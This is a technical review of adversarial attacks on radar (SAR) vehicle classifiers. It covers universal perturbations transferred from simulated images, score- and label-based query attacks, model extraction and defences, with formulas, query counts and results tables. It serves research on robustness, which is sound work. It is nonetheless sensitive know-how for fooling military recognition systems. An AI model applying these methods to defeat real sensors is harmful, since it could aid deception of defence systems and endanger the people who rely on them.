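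Nobody appears to have published a test in which the attacker simulates a radar with a different wavelength, resolution or image-formation method from the victim's. Peng and colleagues suggest restricting the attacker further in future work, through mismatches in imaging method, settings, viewing angle and vehicle types. Data for some of these tests already exist. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) adds the rest of the public MSTAR images to SAMPLE, including other versions of SAMPLE's vehicles and types outside its ten classes. Researchers could use these images to test attacks on a T72 that differs from the simulated one, or on a victim model with a different set of classes from the surrogate's.

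## Can one fixed perturbation fool most images and most models?

An attacker who computes a new perturbation for every image has to know, or closely predict, the image the victim model will receive. A universal perturbation removes this requirement because the attacker computes one pattern in advance and uses it on every image. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* tested such patterns on eight MSTAR classifiers, using surrogate models trained only on simulated vehicle images. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, the best pattern changed 64.6 per cent of predictions on average, compared with 26.7 per cent for plain noise within the same limit. The pattern worked on nearly all images of some vehicles but very few images of others.

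### One pattern for many images

*Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022), which deals with ultra-wideband radar sensors, gives the usual definition. Let f(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to an image x. A perturbation δ is universal if

P( f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − ρ, while |δᵢⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel (i, j).

P is the probability for an image drawn at random from those the classifier may receive, and ρ is the share of images on which the attacker accepts failure. If ρ = 0.3, the fooling ratio must be at least 70 per cent. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) suggest in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* that the existence of such patterns may be more surprising than that of ordinary adversarial examples.

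Unsurprisingly, one fixed perturbation can fool many images when the classifier only adds up weighted pixels. The three-pixel classifier in the first section labeled an image "tank" if s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 was positive and "truck" otherwise. The perturbation computed there lowers s by about 0.38 for any image, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range, so it changes the label to "truck" for every tank with a score below about 0.38.

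The same pattern also lowers the score of every truck image, so the classifier still labels those images as trucks. If half of the images show tanks, the pattern can change at most half of the predictions. With ten classes of equal size, a pattern that pushes every image towards one class can change at most 90 per cent of the predictions.

In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image, so a fixed pattern works only if many images can be pushed toward misclassification in the same direction. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who discovered universal perturbations on photographs, argued that the decision boundaries near different images are geometrically correlated. Radar chips may have even more in common than photographs do, because each shows a single vehicle in the middle with its shadow behind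 it.

### Four objectives

The attacker finds a shared direction by adding the loss gradients over a batch of images and taking the signs of the sum. Suppose the gradients at three images of three pixels each are (2, −1, 0.5), (1, −2, −1) and (1, 1, −1). Their sum is (4, −2, −1.5), so the step brightens the first pixel and darkens the other two. With a step of size ε, the loss rises by 2.5ε for the first image, 4ε for the second and ε for the third. Separate steps for each image would have raised it by 3.5ε, 4ε and 3ε. The shared step is weaker on two of the images, but the attacker needs only one pattern. The attacker then reduces any pixel of the pattern that exceeds the budget and continues with the next batch.

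Peng's group compared four objectives for this search:

1. **Accumulated DeepFool steps.** The attacker goes through the images one at a time. For each, DeepFool finds the smallest additional change that makes the surrogate err, and the attacker adds it to the pattern: δ_new = P(δ + DeepFool(x + δ)). The operation P brings the pattern back within the budget. The process stops when the pattern fools a chosen share of the images.
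2. **Classification loss.** The attacker raises the average of L(f(x + δ), y) over a batch, where y is the correct class. This is ordinary network training in reverse, with the weights fixed and the pattern changing.
3. **Cosine similarity of outputs.** The attacker lowers the cosine between the surrogate's class scores for x and for x + δ. If the scores for three classes change from (3, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 0), the cosine drops from 1 to 0.6. The method needs no correct labels. (The paper describes it as maximizing the similarity, but that would leave the prediction as it was.)
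4. **Data-free activation.** The attacker feeds the pattern alone into the surrogate, without any image, and makes every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible. He maximizes log‖l₁(δ)‖ + log‖l₂(δ)‖ + …, where lᵢ(δ) is the output of layer i. Because of the logarithm, doubling a weak layer's response counts as much as doubling a strong one's. The aim is to drown out the features of the real image.

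"Data-free" applies only to the last step. The attacker still needs a trained surrogate, and somebody had to train it on images.

A fifth approach, which later radar work uses, trains a generator network to turn random noise into perturbations. According to *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), its main advantage is that the generator learns a distribution of universal perturbations instead of just one.

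### From SARSIM to MSTAR

The surrogates were trained on SARSIM, a public set of simulated radar images. Its developers used the published details of the MSTAR radar to compute the echoes of digital vehicle models at matching frequency and angles, then added the shadow, thermal noise and one of three kinds of ground: grass, road or a mixture. The full set has seven types of vehicle, with two models of each.

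Peng's group selected ten of these models, two each of bulldozers, cars, Humvees, tanks and trucks. Each has 216 training images, one from each of 72 directions, five degrees apart, on each of the three grounds. The selection includes no armoured carriers, howitzers or air defence vehicles, which make up six of MSTAR's ten classes.

The group trained eight network designs on SARSIM as surrogates and the same eight on MSTAR as victims. Pairing every surrogate with every victim under four objectives gave 256 combinations. They tested these on the 1,000 images that all eight victims had classified correctly. The table gives the average percentage fooling ratios over the eight victims at 16/255.

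| Objective | Average over all surrogates | Best surrogate | Result with the best surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | 58.4 | MobileNetV2 | 62.4 |
| Cosine similarity | 62.4 | MobileNetV2 | 64.6 |
| Data-free activation | 49.8 | VGG11 | 61.3 |

The accumulated DeepFool steps failed to transfer, which is consistent with the poor transfer of image-specific DeepFool attacks. The method can work on radar images when the attacker has better access. Du, Bi and colleagues (2023) note in *ULAN* that Wang and colleagues used it on SAR classifiers in 2021 with high success rates.

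The headline figure of 64.6 per cent is for the best surrogate, which the group identified by testing the patterns on the victim models. An attacker without access to those models could not do this, so the average over all surrogates is a better estimate of the attacker's success rate. The average is only about two percentage points below the best result for the cosine method, but more than eleven below it for the data-free method.

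A victim's fooling ratio depended mostly on the victim and the objective, and much less on the surrogate. The surrogate mattered more for PGD on SAMPLE, where perturbations computed on ConvNeXt fooled quite different networks from those computed on ResNet-18. It also matters more on photographs. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), one of the methods, M-SGA, computed a pattern on AlexNet and VGG16 together. The pattern fooled VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, on 78.4 per cent of the images, but ResNet152 on only 38.0 per cent.

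If the choice of surrogate hardly matters, training it on vehicle images may not matter much either. One could test this by computing a pattern on a network with random weights. If that pattern fooled the MSTAR classifiers almost as often as one from a trained surrogate, the simulated images would have contributed little.

AConvNet was the most resistant network under all three objectives that worked. Peng's group suggests that rescaling may have weakened the patterns, because AConvNet takes images of 88 by 88 pixels and the other seven take 224 by 224. However, SqueezeNet takes the larger size and was nearly as resistant. The best cosine pattern reached 48.7 per cent on SqueezeNet and 45.3 per cent on AConvNet.

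### How much would noise have done?

The first section compared the classification-loss pattern with uniform noise by subtracting one error rate from the other. This understates the pattern's effect on fragile networks, because noise leaves few correct answers for the pattern to change. A fairer measure is the percentage of noise-resistant images that the pattern fools. If noise causes errors on a share n of all images and the pattern on a share p, this percentage is at least (p − n)/(1 − n). For DenseNet121, where p is 79.6 per cent and n is 62.9 per cent, the minimum is 16.7/37.1, or 45 per cent. The minimum is between 38 and 66 per cent for seven of the eight networks, and 14 per cent for ShuffleNetV2.

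The advantage over noise also depends on the budget. The next table gives average fooling ratios, in per cent, for the best cosine pattern. In the last column, the pixels of the attacked images were multiplied by random noise, which imitates additional speckle.

| Budget | Uniform noise | Fixed pattern | Fixed pattern with multiplicative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8.6 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 16/255 | 26.7 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
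| 24/255 | 37.8 | 73.6 | 61.3 |
| 32/255 | 45.8 | 79.3 | 68.0 |

The pattern's lead over noise is widest at 16/255, at about 38 percentage points, and narrows to about 33 at 32/255. At the largest budget, noise causes slightly more errors than the pattern on MobileNetV2 (84.2 against 83.6 per cent) and ShuffleNetV2 (89.3 against 88.8). The 79.3 per cent average therefore overstates the pattern's own effect, although AConvNet still misclassifies 65.7 per cent of images with the pattern and only 2.1 per cent with noise.

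The fragility of the MSTAR victim models may also explain why the attack succeeded more often there than on SAMPLE. On SAMPLE, the DF-UA and CS-UA patterns, also made from simulated images, had success rates of only 28.2 and 25.7 per cent, even though the simulated vehicles matched the real ones. The SAMPLE victims made almost no errors under noise. Counting only the errors beyond the noise rate, the MSTAR figure is about 38 per cent, much closer to the SAMPLE results.

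### Speckle and filters

Multiplicative noise weakened the patterns more than any other disturbance that Peng's group tried. At 8/255, it removed almost half of the errors. At 16/255, it most helped AConvNet and SqueezeNet, the two models that best resisted plain noise. It cut the cosine pattern's fooling ratio from 45.3 to 20.6 per cent for AConvNet and from 48.7 to 24.9 per cent for SqueezeNet, but only from 77.4 to 71.9 per cent for ShuffleNetV2.

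Even these lower figures may overstate the pattern's effect, because some of the remaining errors may be due to the noise itself. A network that makes mistakes under ordinary noise probably also makes some under multiplicative noise, and the group published no error rates for images with multiplicative noise but no pattern.

Filtering gave less protection. Gaussian blur reduced the average at 16/255 from 64.6 to 59.1 per cent, while a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, left it at 64.2. The median filter raised the rate for AConvNet to 55.7 per cent and for SqueezeNet to 55.5. Again there is no control, here for the effect of filtering itself. A 7 by 7 pixel filter covers about 1.4 by 1.4 metres, so it removes real detail from a radar chip, and the victims had not learned to classify filtered images.

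Blurring might still help an operator when the perturbation budget is small. At 8/255, Gaussian blur reduced the average fooling rate from 36.8 to 22.6 per cent. Most of the reduction came from fragile networks. DenseNet121's rate fell from 57.0 to 18.6 per cent and ShuffleNetV2's from 59.1 to 25.8 per cent, perhaps because these networks react strongly to any fine-grained change.

### Some vehicles are fooled, others hardly at all

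The overall fooling ratio was 64.6 per cent, but the rate varied widely between vehicle classes. The table shows the percentage of images in each class on which the best cosine pattern fooled the classifier at 16/255, with the average, lowest and highest rates among the eight victim models.

| Vehicle | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 howitzer | 97.1 | 86 | 100 |
| D7 bulldozer | 94.0 | 81 | 100 |
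| BTR60 carrier | 90.9 | 70 | 99 |
| ZIL131 truck | 80.5 | 58 | 98 |
| T62 tank | 80.1 | 25 | 100 |
| BRDM2 carrier | 75.8 | 44 | 95 |
| ZSU234 air defence vehicle | 59.4 | 0 | 100 |
| BMP2 carrier | 30.8 | 4 | 66 |
| BTR70 carrier | 21.4 | 0 | 80 |
| T72 tank | 15.9 | 0 | 100 |

The average for the T72 comes almost entirely from DenseNet121, which misclassified all 100 T72 images, and five other networks misclassified none. The ZSU234 accounts for much of the difference in overall fooling ratio between networks. VGG11, AConvNet and SqueezeNet had the lowest overall ratios and were the only networks that classified at least 90 per cent of the ZSU234 images correctly.

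The wrong answers went mainly to a few classes, which Peng's group calls dominant labels. BMP2 was a dominant label for all eight victim models, and T72 for all but DenseNet121. For example, AlexNet misclassified 88 of the 100 ZSU234 images, 62 as T72, 22 as ZIL131 and 4 as BMP2. Classifiers tend to be hard to fool about vehicles whose class is a dominant label, for the same reason that the trucks remained trucks in the three-pixel example. A pattern that moves images towards "T72" gives the classifier more evidence for the correct answer when the vehicle is a T72.

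Attacks computed for each image also push images into a few wrong classes, but which classes depends more on the vehicle. On photographs with 1,000 classes, by contrast, researchers have found that a universal perturbation sends most images to one dominant class. Peng's group proposes that on radar chips the universal perturbation triggers false features in the network, which combine with the vehicle's real features to support one of several labels.

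This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out a simpler one, that a network may output "BMP2" or "T72" for any unfamiliar image, regardless of the cause. The noise test could distinguish the two if the results showed which wrong classes were predicted, but the group published only total fooling ratios for noise.

For an attacker, the mix of vehicles matters more than the overall average, which comes from a test set with equal numbers of all ten types. A unit with equal numbers of T72s and BMP2s could expect the pattern to work on about 23 per cent of images, and one with howitzers and trucks on about 89 per cent. Even a successful attack may be undesirable if it makes the classifier report a truck as a tank.

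A sudden surplus of BMP2s and T72s could also make the operator suspicious. Peng's group makes a similar point about attacks that affect every class, and suggests perturbations that change the classifier's answer for chosen classes, such as tanks, but have little effect on the others. That would remove some of the advantage of a universal pattern, because the attacker would have to decide in advance which vehicles to protect.

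### How black was the box?

The surrogates had no access to MSTAR images or to the victims' outputs, which makes the experiment much stricter than transfer between networks trained on the same data. The name "fully black-box" still promises more than the set-up delivers, because several choices matched the victims:

- SARSIM's developers simulated MSTAR's frequency and resolution. An attacker might learn these through intelligence.
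- The surrogates learned from images at a depression angle of 17 degrees, exactly the angle of the victims' training images.
- Surrogates and victims both had ten classes, even though the classes themselves differed.
- Both went through the same cropping and scaling to values between 0 and 1.
- The researchers placed the pattern exactly on the chip that the victim received.

Every surrogate design also appeared among the victims, but this made little difference. Excluding the MobileNetV2 victim lowers the average for the best cosine pattern only from 64.6 to 63.2 per cent. The study did not vary the other conditions, so their effect on the MSTAR result is unknown.

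In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such prior knowledge helps attacks on photographs. They found that nearly all of the many published transfer attacks they list used surrogates and victims trained on overlapping data. They collected about two million pictures from the internet to build an independent training set. They trained surrogates with 2, 14 or about 25 classes on some of these pictures, and trained generators to produce perturbations that fool several surrogates at once.

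The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across three victim networks trained on ImageNet. In the last column, the surrogates were also trained on ImageNet, with the same 1,000 classes.

| Surrogates attacked together | Own data, 2 classes | Own data, 14 classes | Own data, about 25 classes | Victims' data and classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
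| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | not given | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | not given | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Sharing the victim models' data and classes added 4 to 14 points to the results with about 25 classes, and 24 points to the only comparable result with two classes. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that most published tests overestimate transfer. But the experiment changed the data and the number of classes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

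More classes in the surrogate usually helped, but the ResNet ensemble gave a slightly worse result with about 25 classes than with 14. The group also reversed the roles, using ImageNet networks as surrogates and the networks trained on internet pictures as victims. For the first ensemble in the table, accuracy then dropped by 33.8 points for victims with two classes, 43.9 for those with 14 and 27.3 for those with about 25. These results do not fit the group's conclusion that transfer improves as the surrogate and victim get closer in number of classes.

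Matching the number of classes may have helped Peng's surrogates on radar images, but by how much is unknown. A direct test would be simple, because SARSIM has fourteen vehicle models. Researchers could train surrogates on two, five, ten and fourteen of them, then use each surrogate to attack the same MSTAR victims.

When the generator learned to turn one fixed noise image into a single universal perturbation, the victims' accuracy dropped by 14.3 points. The drop was 20.5 points when it learned from many noise images and could therefore produce many perturbations. A larger generator reduced accuracy less, by 10.7 and 13.9 points respectively. Jalwana and colleagues suspect that a single pattern fits the surrogate too closely. These tests used surrogates with only two classes, which gave the weakest attacks, so the difference may be smaller in other settings.

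### Later methods for radar

Later work on radar images mostly trains a generator instead of optimizing one pattern. *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack for DNN-Based Models of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator against an attenuator, as TAN does, but for universal perturbations. In principle, this favours patterns that do not depend on fine details, because fine details are the easiest for the attenuator to destroy.

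Wan and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often on unknown models than recent universal methods and changes the images less visibly, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. They also designed it for attackers who have few radar images. Their "black-box" setting seems to mean that the attacker cannot see the victim model, while Peng's experiment also withheld all real images. A higher success rate in Wan's setting would therefore not show that the method is better when the attacker has no real images.

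Methods that compute the pattern without any images have become more effective on photographs. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports an average fooling rate of 70.1 per cent on networks other than the surrogate, GoogLeNet, compared with 69.6 per cent for an earlier data-free method in the same test. The newer method also transferred better overall than methods that used ImageNet pictures, although those fooled the surrogate more often. On radar images, the data-free objective was the weakest of the three that worked in 2022, so the newer versions may be worth testing there. *SAIPAS* cites one radar attack of this type, which uses "dual-diversity augmentation" and aims to be independent of both data and model.

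In the experiments on photographs, the surrogate and victim models had all learned from ImageNet, which is the weakness that Jalwana's group criticized. An attacker who computes a pattern without images still benefits from the victim's training data if someone else trained the surrogate on it.

### A smaller pattern that moves with the vehicle

All the patterns discussed so far cover the whole chip, so the attacker has to know how the victim's system will crop the image. ULAN avoids this problem by changing only a square around the vehicle. Its generator turns random noise into a pattern of 44 by 44 pixels, a quarter of the area of the 88 by 88 image that the classifier receives. A separate network trained on MSTAR computes a heatmap of the pixels that matter most for its answer, and the centre of the heatmap determines where the pattern goes.

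The square is about nine metres wide at MSTAR's pixel spacing. A tank covers roughly 600 of its 1,936 pixels, so most of the pixels ULAN changes in the "target region" are shadow and ground near the vehicle.

Du and colleagues compared ULAN with three generators that change the whole chip. They tested each on six networks, first with the pattern in the expected position and then after randomly cropping the image again, which could cut off part of a pattern that covered the whole chip. The table gives the mean classification accuracy (per cent) over the six networks after the attack. Mean accuracy before the attack was about 96 per cent.

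| Generator | Expected crop | Random second crop |
|---|---|---|
| ULAN, quarter of the chip | 20.3 | 20.9 |
| UAN, whole chip | 15.2 | 38.0 |
| U-Net, whole chip | 18.8 | 47.4 |
| ResNet generator, whole chip | 24.5 | 47.7 |

With the expected crop, ULAN does slightly worse than two of the three larger patterns. After the second crop, it is by far the most effective. The other generators lose much of their effect but still cause errors on more than half of the images.

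In this test, the pattern moved with the vehicle, so it stayed in the right place on the vehicle even though the crop was wrong. The test did not cover a pattern placed several pixels away from its intended position. ULAN allows for that only slightly, by randomly shifting the pattern by up to five pixels in each direction during training.

With only 50 training images, five for each vehicle, the generator's results differed by less than five percentage points from those with the full set of 2,747. Du and colleagues attribute this partly to the similar layout of all radar chips. ULAN can also produce a pattern that steers classifiers towards a chosen wrong class. With such patterns, the six victim models assigned an average of 84.9 per cent of the images to the chosen class, compared with about 10 per cent without an attack, because that class is one of ten.

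The attacker had a large advantage in these experiments, because Du and colleagues trained a separate generator against each victim model using that model's own gradients. They call the attack "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the victim model during training but not afterward. They also penalized the pattern's overall magnitude but set no maximum change per pixel, so their results are not directly comparable with Peng's, which used a per-pixel limit of 16/255.

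It is not known whether a small pattern near the vehicle would transfer between networks. Du and colleagues found that different networks produce similar heatmaps, concentrated on the vehicle, and hope that attacks on these shared regions will transfer. But when Kim and colleagues tested image-specific attacks, changes to the vehicle alone fooled other networks on only 4.9 per cent of the images. The two studies tested different regions, because ULAN's square also includes ground and shadow. Training the generator on one network and testing its patterns on the other five would give a first answer. Du and colleagues list better transfer between networks as future work.

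## What can an attacker learn from a limited number of queries?

An attacker who relies on transfer cannot tell beforehand whether a perturbation will fool the victim model. With query access, the attacker can submit the perturbed image, check the model's output and change the perturbation if it failed. The main drawback is the number of queries this can take. At least one recent method fools ordinary photograph classifiers almost every time within 1,000 queries per image. Radar researchers have tested few query attacks, and summaries of their results rarely mention how many queries the attacks used.

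### Measuring the gradient from scores

Score-based attacks need a system that returns a score or probability for every class. The most direct method measures the gradient by finite differences. The attacker brightens one pixel by a small amount h and submits the image, then darkens the same pixel by h and submits it again. If L₊ and L₋ are the losses he computes from the two answers, the gradient at that pixel is about

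(L₊ − L₋) / 2h

The three-pixel classifier in the first section gave its image a score of s = 0.30. Moving the first pixel up and down by 0.01 changes the score to 0.32 and 0.28, so the slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2, which is that pixel's weight. Measuring all three weights takes six queries. A chip of 88 by 88 pixels needs 2 × 7,744 = 15,488 queries for one gradient, and ten steps of PGD need 154,880.

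An attacker can save queries by changing many pixels together. If he brightens or darkens whole blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, he has only 121 blocks to measure and can estimate the gradient with 242 queries, but the estimate contains no detail within a block.

The attacker can also estimate the slope of the loss along a random pattern that covers the whole chip, by querying the classifier once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted. Multiplying each of several patterns by its slope and adding the results gives an estimate of the gradient. For a chip of 7,744 pixels and n random patterns at right angles to one another, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(n/7,744). Fifty patterns require 100 queries and give a cosine of about 0.08, so a small step along the estimate raises the loss about 8 per cent as much as the best possible step of the same length.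 The attacker can draw new patterns at every step, and many weak steps may be enough if the query budget is large.

Random search needs no gradient. The Square Attack picks a random square in the image, changes its pixels as far as the budget allows, and keeps the change only if the correct class's score falls relative to the other classes. In the three-pixel example, with single pixels in place of squares, the attacker might first darken the first pixel by 0.063. The score falls from 0.30 to 0.17, so he keeps the change. Darkening the second pixel raises the score to 0.36, so he undoes it. Brightening that pixel instead lowers the score to just below zero, and the classifier labels the image "truck". The attack took three queries, half as many as measuring the gradient once.

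### Following the boundary with labels alone

If the classifier in the example returned only labels, it would output "tank" both before and after the attacker darkened the first pixel, so the attacker would not know that he had made progress.

Decision-based attacks start from an image that the victim model already assigns to a wrong class and move it towards the original. Suppose the original shows a tank and the attacker starts from an image of a truck. He submits the image halfway between them, and the model classifies it as a truck. A quarter of the way from the tank to the truck, the model still answers "truck", but at an eighth it answers "tank". After three queries, the attacker knows that the boundary lies between an eighth and a quarter of the way, and each further query halves that interval.

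This line crosses the boundary three sixteenths of the way along, where the first pixel differs from the original by 0.09. That exceeds the usual budget of 0.063. Elsewhere on the boundary there is a point where no pixel differs by more than 0.05, but the attacker has to find it.

The Boundary Attack takes a small random step roughly along the boundary, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. HopSkipJump chooses its direction more carefully. At a point on the boundary, it submits many slightly different images, each with a random pattern u added, and computes

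direction = average of (a · u), where a = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct

The average points roughly to the side where the label is wrong. The attack moves in that direction, searches again for the boundary on the line back to the original image, and repeats. Each answer contains only one bit of useful information, so label-only attacks usually need more queries than score-based ones.

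### Starting from a surrogate

An attacker can use a surrogate model's gradient instead of estimating a direction through many queries. By the formula above, an attacker using random patterns needs about 620 queries to find a direction with a cosine of 0.2 with the victim's gradient on an 88 by 88 chip. If the surrogate's gradient already has that cosine, the attacker saves those queries at every step.

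An attacker can also use several surrogates to prepare different adversarial versions of the same image, then submit each one. If four candidates each had an even chance of success and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 94 per cent of the time. Attacks on the same image probably tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a few queries show whether a particular image fools the victim, which the attacker could not predict from the surrogates.

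Experiments on photographs confirm that the combination saves queries. Suya and colleagues saved about 70 per cent of the queries by starting from images they had already attacked on their own models, according to *STBA* (Liu, Lam and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks with few queries. For systems that return only labels, Park (2024) used a trained surrogate to guide the search and reports, in *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack*, a success rate about five times that of the methods used for comparison.

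BASES, another combined method, attacks several surrogates together and uses the victim's outputs to adjust each surrogate's weight. With three surrogates, the attacker adjusts three weights instead of 7,744 pixels.

### Training a surrogate on the victim's answers

The attacker can also use his queries to copy the victim model. He submits a set of images, records the outputs and trains a network to reproduce them, then uses this network as a surrogate. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes choosing a suitable architecture and collecting enough informative outputs as the two main difficulties.

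The reported number of queries needed to imitate a neural network varies widely. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) reports one case in which 300 were enough. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) needed 2 million to copy a classifier of house numbers and 20 million to copy one that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. The copies reached 99 and 92 per cent of the original classifiers' accuracy, respectively.

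Truong and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no images at all. A generator network produced artificial images, and the attacker used the victim's answers to learn which were worth submitting. They estimated the gradients for this by finite differences again, changing the images slightly and comparing the scores. *CaBaGe* (2024) notes that this approach needs many queries and works less well when the victim returns only labels. Later methods try to make the artificial images more varied, so that the attacker learns more from each answer. *SCME* (2023) reports an average improvement of 11.43 per cent over earlier methods for untargeted attacks with few queries, on five datasets. *Power of Diversity* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 14 and 7 per cent on two collections of photographs.

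At 1,000 queries per image, altering 20,000 images by direct attack takes 20 million queries, as many as building a copy of the victim classifier. For fewer images, the direct attack takes fewer queries. But the copy has two advantages against a radar system. The attacker can use it to compute perturbations after losing access to the victim, including for images that did not exist when they had access. They can also build it from queries that look like ordinary, varied radar images, whereas a direct attack submits hundreds of nearly identical ones.

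A radar attacker would probably start by submitting simulated images of vehicles. He would learn from the answers which classes the victim distinguishes, and training his surrogate on them might correct some of its differences from the victim. The number of queries this would take is unknown. The surrogate's accuracy would be a poor measure of success, because on SAMPLE the surrogates that recognized real vehicles best did not produce the attacks that transferred best.

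### Query attacks on radar classifiers

Most of the radar work uses differential evolution, a form of random search. The attacker keeps a population of candidate perturbations, each described by a few numbers, such as the row, column and brightness of one altered pixel. He makes a new candidate by adding part of the difference between two candidates to a third. For example, adding half the difference between (42, 50, 0.8) and (38, 46, 0.6) to (40, 44, 0.9) gives (42, 46, 1.0). He submits the image with this change to the classifier, and the new candidate replaces an old one if it lowers the correct class's score more than the old one did. A population of 100 over 50 rounds takes 5,000 queries for one image.

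The method suits perturbations with few parameters, so radar researchers have mainly used it to change a few pixels by a large amount. Such attacks limit the number of pixels changed instead of using the 16/255 limit.

In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and colleagues (2024) applied the one-pixel attack to five networks. This attack changes a single pixel, and originally used differential evolution on photographs. In one version the pixel could be anywhere in the image, and in the other it had to be on the target. The table gives error rates in per cent.

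| Victim model | Before the attack | One pixel anywhere | One pixel on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2.8 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| AlexNet | 5.4 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.7 | 35.6 | 8.3 |
| VGG16 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| ResNet50 | 2.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Average | 2.6 | 16.8 | 8.8 |

Changing a single pixel is rarely enough to fool a classifier. When the pixel has to be on the target, the attack's success rate against VGG16 is only about one percentage point above the network's error rate without an attack. GoogLeNet is the exception, but it seems to be vulnerable mainly in the background, because the success rate against it drops by more than three quarters under the same restriction. This agrees with other evidence that some SAR networks depend on the ground around the vehicle.

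The same comparison includes a single gradient-sign step, which averaged 50.4 per cent. That attack needs the victim model's gradient and can change every pixel, so the difference does not measure how much the attacker loses by having only scores.

Success rates appear to be much higher when the attacker changes more pixels. In *Local Aggregative Attack on SAR Image Classification Models*, Du, Bi and colleagues first separate the target from the background by brightness, then use differential evolution on the victim model's probabilities to search for small changes in selected areas. They report a high success rate and some transfer between models.

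Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fast sparse adversarial attack for synthetic aperture radar target recognition*, later tested the local aggregative attack and three other existing attacks on five networks, using MSTAR. All four attacks left GoogLeNet with an accuracy of at least 12.24 per cent, so the local aggregative attack caused errors on at most about 88 per cent of the images. Each changed at least 0.15 per cent of the pixels, or about 25 in a chip of 128 by 128. Wan and colleagues' own method changed fewer than eight pixels and reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 4.58 per cent, but it is not a query attack because they trained its generator using a network's gradients.

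In *Attention Heat Map-Based Black-Box Local Adversarial Attack*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined differential evolution with a map of the image areas that matter most to the classifier. They computed the map with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an answer back through a network's layers and therefore requires its weights, so the attack is black-box only if the map comes from a surrogate. On MSTAR, the attack changed as little as 0.23 per cent of the pixels and raised the success rate by between 0.63 and 33.59 per cent over existing attacks. On FUSAR-Ship, a dataset of ships, it changed as little as 0.13 per cent of the pixels and raised the success rate by between 1.05 and 17.65 per cent.

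*DE-JSMA* (2023) combines differential evolution with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the scores. Attackers normally compute this map from the network's gradients. The method's untargeted attacks succeeded 100 per cent of the time while changing 0.31 per cent of the pixels, and its targeted attacks succeeded 78.79 per cent of the time while changing 0.85 per cent. An attacker who knows which pixels matter therefore has to change very few of them, but finding them with queries alone could be much harder.

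*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* covers the widest range of networks, ten in all, including both convolutional networks and transformers. The attack uses differential evolution to choose the position and strength of artificial scattering centres on the target, and limits their brightness to what a radar could record. Its average success rate was 35.81 per cent. In Peng and colleagues' MSTAR experiment, adding three centres had a lower success rate when the attack was transferred, but a much higher one with full access to the network. One might expect an attacker with scores but no gradients to fall between the two, although the networks and limits were different.

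None of these four evolutionary studies gives a number of queries in its abstract, and only two give the share of changed pixels. A rate of 36 per cent after 500 queries would be a more serious threat than the same rate after 50,000.

There is even less evidence on label-only attacks. Ruan and colleagues list two attacks on radar images that seem to be label-only. A 2021 study by Sun and colleagues used "HJSA", apparently HopSkipJump, and a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues used "DBA", which may be the Boundary Attack. Ruan and colleagues also list radar tests of Sparse-RS and CornerSearch, which search for a few pixels to change. Their overview of methods does not compare success rates or numbers of queries.

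### Orders of magnitude from photographs

Tests on photographs give some idea of the numbers missing from the radar work. Liu, Lam and colleagues say the usual maximum is 10,000 to 100,000 queries per image. Their attack, STBA, estimates a gradient from a batch of random changes, as described above, but moves pixels slightly instead of adding noise. With a maximum of 1,000 queries, its success rate on four datasets was nearly 100 per cent in most cases. The score-based attacks they compared it with mostly stayed below 90 per cent.

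Attacking a radar image chip might take fewer queries than attacking a photograph. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains about 19 times as many numbers as an 88 by 88 chip, so estimating its full gradient by finite differences takes about 19 times as many queries. The difference would be smaller for attacks that change whole blocks of pixels, because they already avoid most of those queries on photographs.

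Defended models are harder to fool. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet networks, including transfer and query-based attacks, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They conclude that even the most advanced do poorly against simple adversarial training. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39 to 2.17 per cent against a defence published in 2020. BASES, which uses queries to adjust its surrogates, fooled the most robust models on only 1.26 per cent of the images. With adversarially trained surrogates, the rate rose to 12.55 per cent. An attacker who knows how the victim was defended can therefore recover some of the lost success, but only a small part at this budget.

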